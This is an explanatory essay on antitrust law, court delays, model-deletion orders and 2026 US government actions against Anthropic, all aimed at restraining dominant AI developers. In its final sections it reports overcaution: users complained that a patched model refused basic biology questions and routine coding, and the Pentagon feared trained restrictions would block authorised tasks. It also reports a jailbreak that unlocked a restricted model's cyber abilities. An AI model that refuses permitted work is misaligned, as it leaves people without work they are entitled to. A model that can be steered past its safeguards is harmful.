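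The participants thought this outcome unlikely. A basic service may cost little to set up, customers tend to stay with the first seller, as many did with ChatGPT, and companies rarely all hold back a product that one of them could sell at a profit. A more realistic worry is a single leading company that would rather keep its model for its own use than sell access at any price.

### Monopoly and refusal under US law

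Under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, a claimant who accuses one company of monopolising a market must prove that the company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power through exclusionary conduct, rather than through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident", as the Supreme Court put it in 1966.

No AI developer clearly meets even the first test, which is monopoly power. US courts rarely find it in a company with less than half of a market. *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, cites an estimate that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on AI models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

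A developer with a decisive lead might well pass the first test, but a better model is a superior product. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court explained that it tolerates monopolies won this way because the chance to charge monopoly prices, at least for a while, persuades companies to take risks and innovate. This reasoning fits an ordinary monopoly that attracts new competitors much better than it fits a lead that lets the developer take over other industries before anyone catches up.

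The best-known exception to a monopolist's freedom to choose its customers comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell the smaller company lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which had given up sales and its customers' goodwill, apparently to weaken its rival, and offered no convincing business reason.

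The Court narrowed this exception in *Trinko*, describing *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. Verizon, a telephone company, had a statutory duty to share its local network with competitors, and a customer of one competitor claimed that Verizon had deliberately given competitors poor service. The Court held that this alleged failure did not violate the Sherman Act. Verizon had never shared its network voluntarily or sold this kind of access to the public, so the Court could not tell from its conduct whether it was sacrificing profit to harm rivals.

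A developer that has never sold its best model is in a stronger position than Verizon because no statute requires it to share anything. It also has not made an earlier voluntary deal or turned down a market price. DevCo could keep its best model for itself indefinitely, and an American court would almost certainly find no violation.

A developer that sells a model to a company and then stops looks more like the defendant in *Aspen Skiing*. But *Novell v. Microsoft*, a 2013 appeals court decision, shows how hard such a case is to win. Microsoft had given outside software companies a way to connect their programs to a part of Windows 95, then withdrew it before the product's release. Novell, which owned the word processor WordPerfect, said Microsoft did this to protect its own Office programs. The court ruled for Microsoft. Novell had to show that Microsoft gave up short-term profits only to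 harm competition, but Microsoft seemed to gain immediately by selling more copies of Office.

Under that test, the more a developer gains from cutting off a competitor, the safer it is. If OpenAI had ended Cursor's access and sold more Codex subscriptions the next day, those sales would have helped its defence. SpaceX would also have had to prove that OpenAI was a monopolist, although Cursor's users relied mainly on other developers' models.

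### Prices too low to match

A leading developer could also drive out its customers by undercutting them. Antitrust law is normally meant to encourage low prices, so the test for predatory pricing is strict. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court required proof that the defendant priced below an appropriate measure of its costs and had a realistic prospect of recovering the losses later through higher prices.

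The Court did not specify which measure of cost to use, but lower courts often use the costs that rise with each additional sale. For an AI developer, these include chips and electricity but generally not training that is already finished. In a hypothetical case, a million tokens cost $2 to produce and must bring in another $3 to pay for training. A developer charging $2.50 loses money overall but probably isn't pricing below cost in the legal sense. A smaller competitor that also has to pay for training may go bankrupt.

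A developer with a small lead would find it hard to recover the losses from pricing below cost, because competitors return as soon as prices rise. A developer with a decisive lead could keep them out, so a claimant could more easily prove that the developer would recover its losses. But such a developer rarely needs to price below cost. If its AI does the same work with fewer people and chips, it can charge less than its competitors and still make a profit.

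A developer could also squeeze a customer that competes with it by charging a high price for its model and a low price for its own product. For example, it might charge a software company $10 for the same amount of model use that it includes in its own $9 coding subscription. In *linkLine* (2009), a case about internet access, the Supreme Court held that a company with no duty to sell to its rivals does not violate the Sherman Act merely by leaving them too little room between its wholesale and retail prices. The software company would have to show that the $9 price was itself predatory.

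### The indispensability test in Europe

EU law prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, and a company can be dominant with a smaller market share than US courts usually require. EU judges have upheld a finding of dominance at just under 40%, in a case where the competitors were much smaller. Anthropic's estimated 40% share might bring it close to dominance, but two large competitors and customers' ability to switch would count strongly against such a finding.

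The basic rule on refusing supply comes from *Bronner*, a 1998 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Mediaprint, a large Austrian newspaper group, ran the country's only nationwide home-delivery service for newspapers. The publisher of a small daily wanted to use it. The Court held that Mediaprint's refusal would be an abuse only if three conditions were met:

- The refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the small publisher in the newspaper market.
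- Mediaprint had no objective justification for it.
- The service was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

The small publisher could use the post, shops and kiosks instead, and these counted as substitutes even if they were less convenient. The publisher would also have had to show that a second delivery service was not viable even for a newspaper as large as Mediaprint's, so being too small to pay for its own service was not enough.

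This test becomes easier to meet for a model that has never been sold as the developer's lead grows. A model isn't indispensable if an equally good one will appear in seven weeks, but rivals can't build a substitute if the lead is decisive. DevCo still sells its older model, however, and could argue that customers can still use it to write software, though less well. Under *Bronner*, an inferior substitute may be enough to defeat their claim. Selling the older model at a high price would then bring in money and help protect the newer one from a legal challenge.

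Later judgments narrowed *Bronner*. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the Court held that a claimant doesn't have to prove indispensability if the dominant company grants access on unfair terms. It had taken a similar view in *TeliaSonera* (2011) of the price squeeze that *linkLine* allowed in the United States.

The *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025 is the closest precedent for AI. Google had refused to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The Court ruled that if a company built its platform for outsiders to use as well as itself, refusing access can be an abuse even when access is not indispensable and the app survives without it. Google could defend itself by showing that access would endanger the platform's security or was technically impossible.

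Developers sell access to their models through interfaces designed for outside software, so this judgment could help a customer they cut off. An older case, *Commercial Solvents* (1974), could also help. The Court found an abuse when a chemical company stopped supplying an ingredient to the maker of a tuberculosis drug because it had decided to make the drug itself. A dominant AI developer that cut off a legal software company in order to sell its own legal software would be doing something very similar.

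*Android Auto* less clearly covers a model that DevCo never put on its platform. DevCo would argue that it built its best model only for itself, which is the situation *Bronner* covers. Its customers would reply that the model is the newest version of a service DevCo already sells. No EU court appears to have decided this, and a final ruling would take years.

### A duty to treat customers alike

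Brookings calls for a new rule because it thinks US antitrust law will not stop developers from cutting off their customers. Its main example is coding tools. Cursor built much of its business on Anthropic's models, and in February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, a direct competitor. By early 2026, these two tools and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot held roughly equal shares of the market, totaling more than 70%. Anthropic has since released tools for legal and financial work, where it also has customers.

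Anthropic had cut off competitors before OpenAI tried to. In 2025 Anthropic ended access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was about to buy. Later that year it cut off OpenAI, which had been comparing Claude with the unreleased GPT-5. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor.

Brookings concedes that such refusals may not work well at present, because a company that loses one model can switch to another of similar quality or to a cheap open-weight model from China. But all three leading American developers might enforce similar policies, and Brookings thinks the risk is real enough to justify a limited rule. It would still let developers compete with their customers, because developers' skills can benefit users. It endorses a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, to ban unreasonable discrimination between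 similarly situated customers. *AI Neutrality* proposes a similar rule that would also count the developer as a user.

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos shows why a safety exception would be necessary. A strict duty to treat customers alike could force a developer to sell unvetted customers a model that finds software weaknesses. The word "unreasonable" allows vetting, as does the security defence in *Android Auto*. But a regulator would have to tell a real safety reason from a pretext, using evidence that the developer mostly controls. One partial solution is to make the developer publish its security requirements in advance and accept any customer that meets them, including competitors.

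One objection is that companies will invest less in a new model if they must share it with rivals, a concern the Supreme Court relied on in *Trinko*. A non-discrimination rule is milder than forced sharing at a low price, since a developer could still charge everyone high prices. But the developer would lose the chance to use the model alone, which is part of the reward for building it. If its lead were only a few weeks, exclusive use would be worth little and the rule would probably do little harm to investment. Exclusive use could be worth more than all the sales revenue if the lead were decisive, so the developer would resist the rule most strongly in the cases where customers had the greatest need for it.

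Administering forced sharing may be the hardest problem. In *Trinko*, the court warned that it would turn courts into central planners who set prices and quantities, and Lord Hoffmann had similar doubts about ordering a company to run a business. A non-discrimination rule, which only requires the regulator to compare customers' terms, seems to avoid this problem except when one of the customers is the developer itself. If a developer charges its own coding division $10 per million tokens, the money never leaves the company, while an outside competitor charged the same price has to pay it. The regulator would need separate accounts for the division, or would have to judge whether the division could survive at that price.

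The Cursor dispute would have tested the rule differently, because OpenAI complained about how Twitter and xAI had behaved, not about Cursor's own conduct. A regulator would have had to decide whether a new owner's record is a reasonable ground for refusing a customer of almost four years. Brookings doesn't expect Congress to pass such a rule in the current political climate.

### Terms that forbid competing models

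Developers also try to stop customers from using their models to compete with them. Brookings quotes terms from all three leading companies. OpenAI forbids using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google forbids using its services for that purpose. Anthropic's terms go further and bar customers from using its services to build any "competing product or service". Read literally, this could put an existing customer in violation as soon as Anthropic enters its market.

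Courts seem unlikely to enforce these terms. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) found that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought money or an injunction for a violation. The paper argues that the terms are weak mainly because copyright probably doesn't protect a model's output or even its weights. A licence is permission to use something the licensor owns, and the developer may own nothing that requires permission.

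The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but US copyright law sometimes overrides a contract that restricts the copying of unprotected material. Judges disagree about when it does. A federal judge in northern California found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data from its site. In 2024, another judge on the same court dismissed similar claims by X, formerly Twitter, against the data company Bright Data, partly because they conflicted with copyright law.

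A contract also binds only those who agree to it. Henderson and Lemley note that if a customer posts a model's answers online, someone else can train a competing model on them without having accepted any terms. They think bans on competition are even harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses, because a court might also strike down a ban on competition under antitrust law or as contrary to public policy. They would rather have statutes than private contracts separate good uses of AI from bad ones.

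However, a developer can act without a court by closing the customer's account, and then the customer has to sue. OpenAI threatened Cursor with this in a notice, and by December OpenAI had obtained the stronger protections it wanted. Even if a judge later held the original terms unenforceable, a small company might already have lost its users.

Weak terms could also lead developers to withhold more of their models. If a developer can't rely on a court to stop customers from copying its model's abilities, the safest course is not to sell the model. For a developer only a few weeks ahead, that would mean losing a lot of revenue to protect an advantage that will soon disappear anyway. But if a developer has a decisive lead, copying may be the only way others could catch up, and keeping the model private would prevent most copying.

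## How long courts have taken to restrain dominant technology firms

A rule against shutting out rivals helps them only if a court enforces it while they are still in business. Three American cases show how long that can take. The US government sued Microsoft over web browsers and Google over internet search, and the game developer Epic Games sued Apple over payments in iPhone apps. Each defendant lost at least part of its case and was still fighting over the remedy more than four years after the suit began.

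### Microsoft and Netscape

In early 1996, more than 70% of web browsing went through Navigator, made by a young company, Netscape. Microsoft saw it as a threat to Windows because programmers could write software for the browser instead of for Windows, and it would run on any computer. Microsoft gave away its own browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows. It also used contracts to stop computer makers from supporting rival products or removing Microsoft's (U.S. Department of Justice, *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12*, 2011).

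In February 1998, a Microsoft employee gave his personal opinion that "the browser battle is close to over." By late summer, Explorer and Navigator each had about half of all browser use. The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, later found that Explorer had become about as good as Navigator but never so much better that many users had a reason to switch. He concluded that without Microsoft's other tactics, Explorer would have gained far less, and far more slowly.

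The Justice Department and a group of states sued three months later, on May 18. According to the D.C. Circuit's later appeal ruling, *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), Jackson put the case on a fast track. He limited each side to 12 main witnesses, took their main testimony in writing, and planned to start the trial within four months. The trial began on October 19.

In November, Netscape agreed to sell itself to the internet provider AOL. Jackson (1999), in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*, found that Netscape could hardly afford its loss of revenue, and that the loss had also discouraged it from improving its technology. AOL could do little to revive Navigator, because its contract with Microsoft required it to favour Internet Explorer until January 2001.

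Jackson ruled in April 2000 that Microsoft had broken antitrust law, and in June he ordered it to split into two companies, one for operating systems and one for applications, but the split never happened. Jackson suspended his order during the appeal, and the appeals court threw it out in June 2001. The court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but it reversed the finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers. It also criticised Jackson for refusing to hear evidence on disputed facts about the remedy, giving secret interviews to reporters and making offensive public remarks about Microsoft's officials, and a different judge took over the case.

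The final judgment of November 12, 2002 (Mackie, *Decade of Antitrust Scrutiny Ends for Microsoft*, 2011) left Microsoft as a single company. It barred the exclusionary practices, required Microsoft to give outsiders the technical information their software needed to work with Windows, and created a committee of technical experts to help enforce these duties. The D.C. Circuit decided the last appeal over the remedy in June 2004 (*Commonwealth of Massachusetts, ex rel. v. Microsoft Corporation*). The judgment expired in May 2011, after Microsoft had twice agreed to extend parts of it. By then, Navigator had faded largely into obscurity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department’s landmark judgment against Microsoft will expire* (2011).

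The Justice Department called the judgment a success. It said nearly every market for the kind of software Microsoft had tried to exclude was more competitive than in 2002, and that the judgment had helped create the conditions for cloud computing and mobile devices to challenge Windows. Bert Foer, president of the American Antitrust Institute, called the remedy "a slap on the wrist" and noted that Windows still ran about 90% of personal computers, according to the law firm Wells Drew. Both could be right, since Microsoft kept the market it had illegally protected while new competitors emerged outside it. But the department was judging its own work, and nobody can say how much the judgment contributed to the rise of phones and cloud services.

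### Google search

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 a federal judge in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. Google had won that monopoly by building a better product. Vaheesan (2026) recalls in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google's cleaner page and excellent results beat AltaVista, Lycos and other early search engines. Google later paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine on their devices, which left newer competitors with fewer ways to reach users.

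The judge announced his remedies in September 2025 and issued the final version late that year. He ordered Google to share search data with competitors and to supply them with syndicated results to show their own users, but he did not break the company up. He also let it keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and other partners. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government has asked the appeals court to reverse the decision on revenue sharing. The states argue that without a ban on paying for default placement, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (brief quoted in Dreid (2026), *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google is also appealing, and says it earned its dominance.

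In October 2026, six years after the suit began, Google still wasn't ready to share the data and results. The judge expressed concern about the delay at a hearing that month, according to *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026). Both sides had already asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9.

The market changed a great deal during the case. OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after the government sued and almost two years before the judge ruled, so the court now has to adapt a remedy for search engines to companies that sell chatbots. Koenig (2026) reports in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* that the technical committee overseeing the remedy thinks Google can supply search results to generative AI companies while blocking "grounding", in which a model bases its answers on those results. Grounding may be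 what those companies want the results for. Several of Google's rivals, along with academics and advocacy groups, told the appeals court in August that the "relatively modest remedies" would leave Google able to dominate both search and AI.

Google lost a second antitrust case, over the tools publishers use to sell online advertising, but again kept its business intact. *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*, a Legal 500 survey from November 2026, reports that the judge found violations in April 2025 but declined in September 2026 to order the sale of Google's ad exchange. She chose rules of conduct, overseen for six years by a monitor and a technical committee. Vaheesan, whose institute filed briefs for the government in both cases, complains that two judges found that Google broke the law and then let it keep its competitive advantages. The Microsoft case suggests one reason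 for the judges' restraint. Jackson ordered the strongest remedy available, and after a year of appeals the government had to start again on a weaker one.

### Epic v. Apple

Apple usually takes 15% to 30% of what people spend in iPhone apps. In August 2020 Epic added its own payment option to its game Fortnite. Apple removed the game from its store, and Epic immediately sued. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims. But she found that Apple had violated California's unfair competition law by stopping developers from telling customers about other ways to pay, as Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge To Contempt Order In Federal Antitrust* explains. She ordered Apple to let them do so. Appeals kept the order from taking effect until early 2024.

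Apple then allowed links to outside payment pages but charged 27% on anything a customer bought within seven days of following one. A developer paying Apple's top rate of 30% kept $7 from a $10 sale through Apple's own payment system. If the same sale came through a link, the developer kept $7.30 but had to pay another company to process the payment, so it gained almost nothing and might end up with less than $7.

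In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt and barred it from charging any commission on outside purchases. According to *Apple's fight with Epic over App Store fees reaches the Supreme Court* (Thubron, 2026), Fortnite returned to the US store after nearly five years. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but let Apple go back and argue for some fee.

Apple told the Supreme Court that the original order never mentioned commissions, and argued that a court can punish a party only if there is no "fair ground of doubt" that it broke the order. Epic replied that Apple knew what it was doing. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Epic Games tells Supreme Court that Apple was rightly held in contempt*, Epic pointed out that the trial court had found a bad-faith cover-up, including a "sham" report to justify the 27% fee.

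Courts have sometimes read injunctions as narrowly as Apple wants. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a judge blocked the US Interior Department's six-month ban on deepwater drilling. The department withdrew the ban and issued a new one to the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court disagreed because the injunction covered only the first ban, as Perez recounts. An AI developer could easily exploit this reading. If a court forbade it to use a named model in some market, it could train a slightly different model and use that.

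### Lawsuits and AI leads compared

| | Microsoft | Google search | Epic v. Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit filed | May 1998 | October 2020 | August 2020 |
| Court finds a violation | April 2000 | August 2024 | September 2021 |
| First remedy | June 2000: break-up, never carried out | September 2025: data sharing and syndicated results | September 2021: outside payment links |
| Later order | November 2002: rules of conduct | None yet | April 2025: contempt and a ban on commissions |
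| Appeals | Decided June 2001 and June 2004 | Pending | Decided 2023 and December 2025; Supreme Court review pending |
| Time from suit to a working remedy | 4 years 6 months | Over 6 years, with data sharing still not ready | 4 years 8 months |

The median lead of the best AI model has recently been about seven weeks. The Microsoft case took about 33 times as long. Even GPT-4's lead of about a year would have ended before any of these courts found a violation.

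The appeals court in the Microsoft case thought three years from complaint to appeal was quick for a case of that size, and it cited others that had taken five or six. But six years had passed since the first conduct in dispute, which the court said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". It warned that by the time a court rules, innovation may have made the illegal conduct obsolete, so an order to stop it would achieve little. A break-up is also difficult, because the judge must restore competition to a market that has changed since the violation began.

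A late judgment may not matter much if the developer is only weeks ahead, because its rivals will usually have caught up anyway. A decisive lead is more like Microsoft's position in operating systems, which outlasted the case against it. The court would still find the developer dominant when it ruled, but the rivals it wanted to protect might be gone. Meanwhile, if the developer's capital doubled every year, it would grow about 23-fold in four and a half years.

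### Preliminary injunctions

A court can act much sooner by granting a preliminary injunction, an order that usually keeps things as they are until the judge decides who is right. In *Winter* (2008), a case about Navy sonar and whales, the US Supreme Court said a claimant must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. Irreparable harm is harm that money can't put right later, and the Court held that a mere possibility of it is not enough.

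Microsoft faced such an order before the main case began. In October 1997 the Justice Department accused it of breaking an earlier settlement by requiring computer makers to take Explorer along with Windows 95. Jackson granted a preliminary injunction in December, less than two months later. Within four days, Microsoft (1997) announced that it was appealing but had written to the manufacturers to comply with the order. The order lasted about six months, until an appeals court struck it down in June 1998 (CNNfn, *Court lifts Microsoft ban*, 1998). The court also held that the bundling did not violate the settlement.

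In May 1998, the government brought its larger suit against Microsoft and asked for a preliminary injunction to prevent irreparable harm to competition in browsers (Jackson, 1998, *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*). Judge Jackson combined the hearing on that request with the trial. This probably brought the trial forward, but it also meant that no early order protected Netscape, which agreed to be sold a month after the trial began.

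In its long dispute with LinkedIn over data scraping, hiQ obtained a preliminary injunction against LinkedIn's block, and an appeals court twice upheld the order. hiQ lost in 2022, but the injunction had given it years of protection that it would not have had if it had waited for a final judgment.

A company that loses access to an AI model might ask for the same protection. If it can switch to a model that is almost as good, it will struggle to show irreparable harm. This is much easier to show when the developer has a decisive lead, because without a substitute, damages are hard to calculate and money can't repair the harm. But the company must also show that it will probably win its case, and US antitrust law rarely requires a firm to supply a rival.

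An existing customer has a better chance of getting an early injunction than a company that wants a model the developer never sold, because judges are more cautious about changing an existing arrangement than about preserving one. A private claimant also normally has to post security to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. If the developer could plausibly claim losses in the billions, a small customer might be unable to afford this. The federal government doesn't have to post security, so it is better placed to ask for an early injunction.

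### Deleting a model or banning its use

An order to change future conduct may do little about a capability a company already has. Perez identifies two orders that address the capability itself, one requiring the company to destroy the model and one forbidding the company to use it.

In 2021, the FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" from its biometric data. Deleting only the photographs would have left the company with the model. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because the company has to give up what it gained by breaking the law.

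A 2024 court order, which the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to, gave the company 45 days to delete the images it had collected for facial recognition and any models derived from them. The order also banned Rite Aid from using any facial recognition system in its shops or online for five years. The agreed judgment that ended hiQ's dispute with LinkedIn similarly required hiQ to destroy its source code and the data it had taken.

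These are useful precedents, but they involve far less valuable technology than a leading developer's best model. Rite Aid could go on selling medicines without facial recognition. Destroying a model also makes most sense when the company built it illegally, such as by collecting data without consent. If DevCo built its model lawfully and then used it to exclude competitors illegally, a ban on that use would fit the violation better and let everyone else keep benefiting from the model.

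Hidden copies make a deletion order hard to check. Perez points out that further training makes it harder still, because it can change a model so much that an inspector may not recognise it as derived from the forbidden one. Like Everalbum, Rite Aid only had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. A ban on use requires checks for as long as it lasts. An inspector can visit a Rite Aid shop and look for cameras, but a developer could run a banned model inside its own data centres without anyone outside noticing.

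Perez thinks an agency could learn to verify compliance through continuing supervision, while a court that issues a single deletion order may lack the access and expertise. The technical committees in the Microsoft and Google cases partly address this problem, and the Justice Department called the Microsoft committee "invaluable". A similar committee for an AI developer would need access to records of what the developer's chips were running, and enough skill to detect false records. It would be hardest to staff when one developer was far ahead, because that developer would employ many of the people who understood its systems.

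### Obedience to orders

The strongest reason for confidence in the courts is that none of these companies openly refused to recognise a court's authority, although they were among the richest in the world. Microsoft complied with an order while appealing it and later accepted longer supervision. Apple tried to get around its order, but it let Fortnite back once a judge held it in contempt. Judgments can also restrain companies that aren't in court. The appeals court in the Microsoft case noted that other firms learn from judgments what the law allows, and that the threat of private damages claims deters some firms from testing the law's limits. The government's victory over Microsoft did lead to a wave of private lawsuits.

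Most of the court orders that dominant technology firms obeyed left their main source of power intact. Microsoft kept Windows, and Google could still pay for default placement while it appealed. Apple resisted its order when full compliance would have cost it commissions. Judge Jackson's order to break up Microsoft would have taken much more from the company, but it never took effect, so we don't know whether Microsoft would have obeyed it. A developer with a decisive lead would have far more to lose from an order to delete its best model or share it with rivals, and it would gain more from each month of appeals.

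## Government orders against Anthropic in 2026

The courts took years to restrain Microsoft, Google and Apple. In June 2026 the US government used export rules to get two of Anthropic's AI models off the market in one evening, without going to court. Earlier that year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a supplier because the company would not drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its models. Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

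### The export directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export control directive that cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic did not name a statute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The letter required Anthropic to suspend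 all access to both models by foreign nationals, wherever they were, including the company's foreign employees.

Export controls let the department restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreigners. They also apply inside the United States, where giving controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Greenberg Traurig calls the directive the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. AI models need no general licence that the government could suspend, but export law let it achieve much the same result.

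The directive allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic switched them off for every customer, saying it had to do so to ensure compliance. An email address and a credit card don't reveal a customer's nationality, and many people reach Claude through other companies' software, which sends requests to the model automatically. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the letter arrived. By Anthropic's account, the government had in effect recalled a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

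The government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), Amazon had reportedly told the administration about a technique that gave access to Mythos 5's abilities, and the White House worried that China could use it. Anthropic, however, said the technique was to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed revealed a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

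Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, but it also said that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks. If that is true, the government could have stopped almost any leading model for the same reason, and it chose to stop Anthropic's.

### How access returned

The ban ended through negotiation. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter account of the dispute, the government told Anthropic on June 26 that it could restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress", and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for testing the security of AI models. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards against the technique Amazon's researchers had found.

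Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. It now blocked some cybersecurity questions and passed them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some users complained that it had also become worse at ordinary coding and refused basic biology questions. Anthropic admitted that some routine coding tasks would go to the older model and promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests.

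The Commerce Department therefore got Anthropic to change its product by forbidding it to sell the old version. Courts are reluctant to order a company to perform a service, but an official who can stop a business may get it to perform to some extent as a condition of restarting. California had similar leverage when it suspended Cruise's permits. Anthropic had a particular reason to settle quickly, because it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public earlier that month and investors would want to know whether it could sell its best models.

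This leverage depends on the developer wanting to sell its model. DevCo keeps its best model for itself, so an order to withhold that model from customers would not hurt DevCo.

The directive might even have helped a developer like DevCo. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees, but not its American employees, from using the two models. Anthropic said it was removing access for all users but did not say whether this included its American staff. If they kept using the models, Anthropic had lawful, exclusive use of its best technology for 19 days, which is what a developer that withholds its technology wants. To prevent this, an order would have to expressly cover internal use, and compliance would then be as hard to check as with any other ban on using a model.

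The episode is still strong evidence that a state can stop a leading developer from selling a model. Anthropic had staff, customers and a planned share sale in the United States, and it complied the same evening with an order it thought mistaken. Nobody ordered it to build anything, share its technology with a rival or pay anyone, so the episode is not evidence that the state could have enforced such an order.

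### Two limits on military use

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The dispute grew out of a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic in July 2025. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would direct deadly force by itself. But Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

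In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the two limits. The judge later noted that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national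 security, while the second implied it was essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

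### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and different courts review actions taken under each. So on March 9 Anthropic filed one case in San Francisco and another in the appeals court in Washington, D.C.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Anthropic's request to block it during the case | Granted March 26 | Refused April 8 |
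| Decision | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin considered Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans as well as the designation. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the government stopped relying on that argument after Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. An email from a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, also undermined the government's case. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

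Lin also ruled that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Those words poorly describe a supplier that openly states its terms and offers to help its customer leave. The statute also did not allow Hegseth to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military.

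The Washington court read the other statute, Section 4713, more broadly. It includes the words "otherwise manipulate", and the majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, the statute can cover a supplier that has no bad motive. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might use them to block tasks the military considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the statute in Lin's case.

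Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Her objection seems right about the consequences. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could probably blacklist any developer under the majority's reading.

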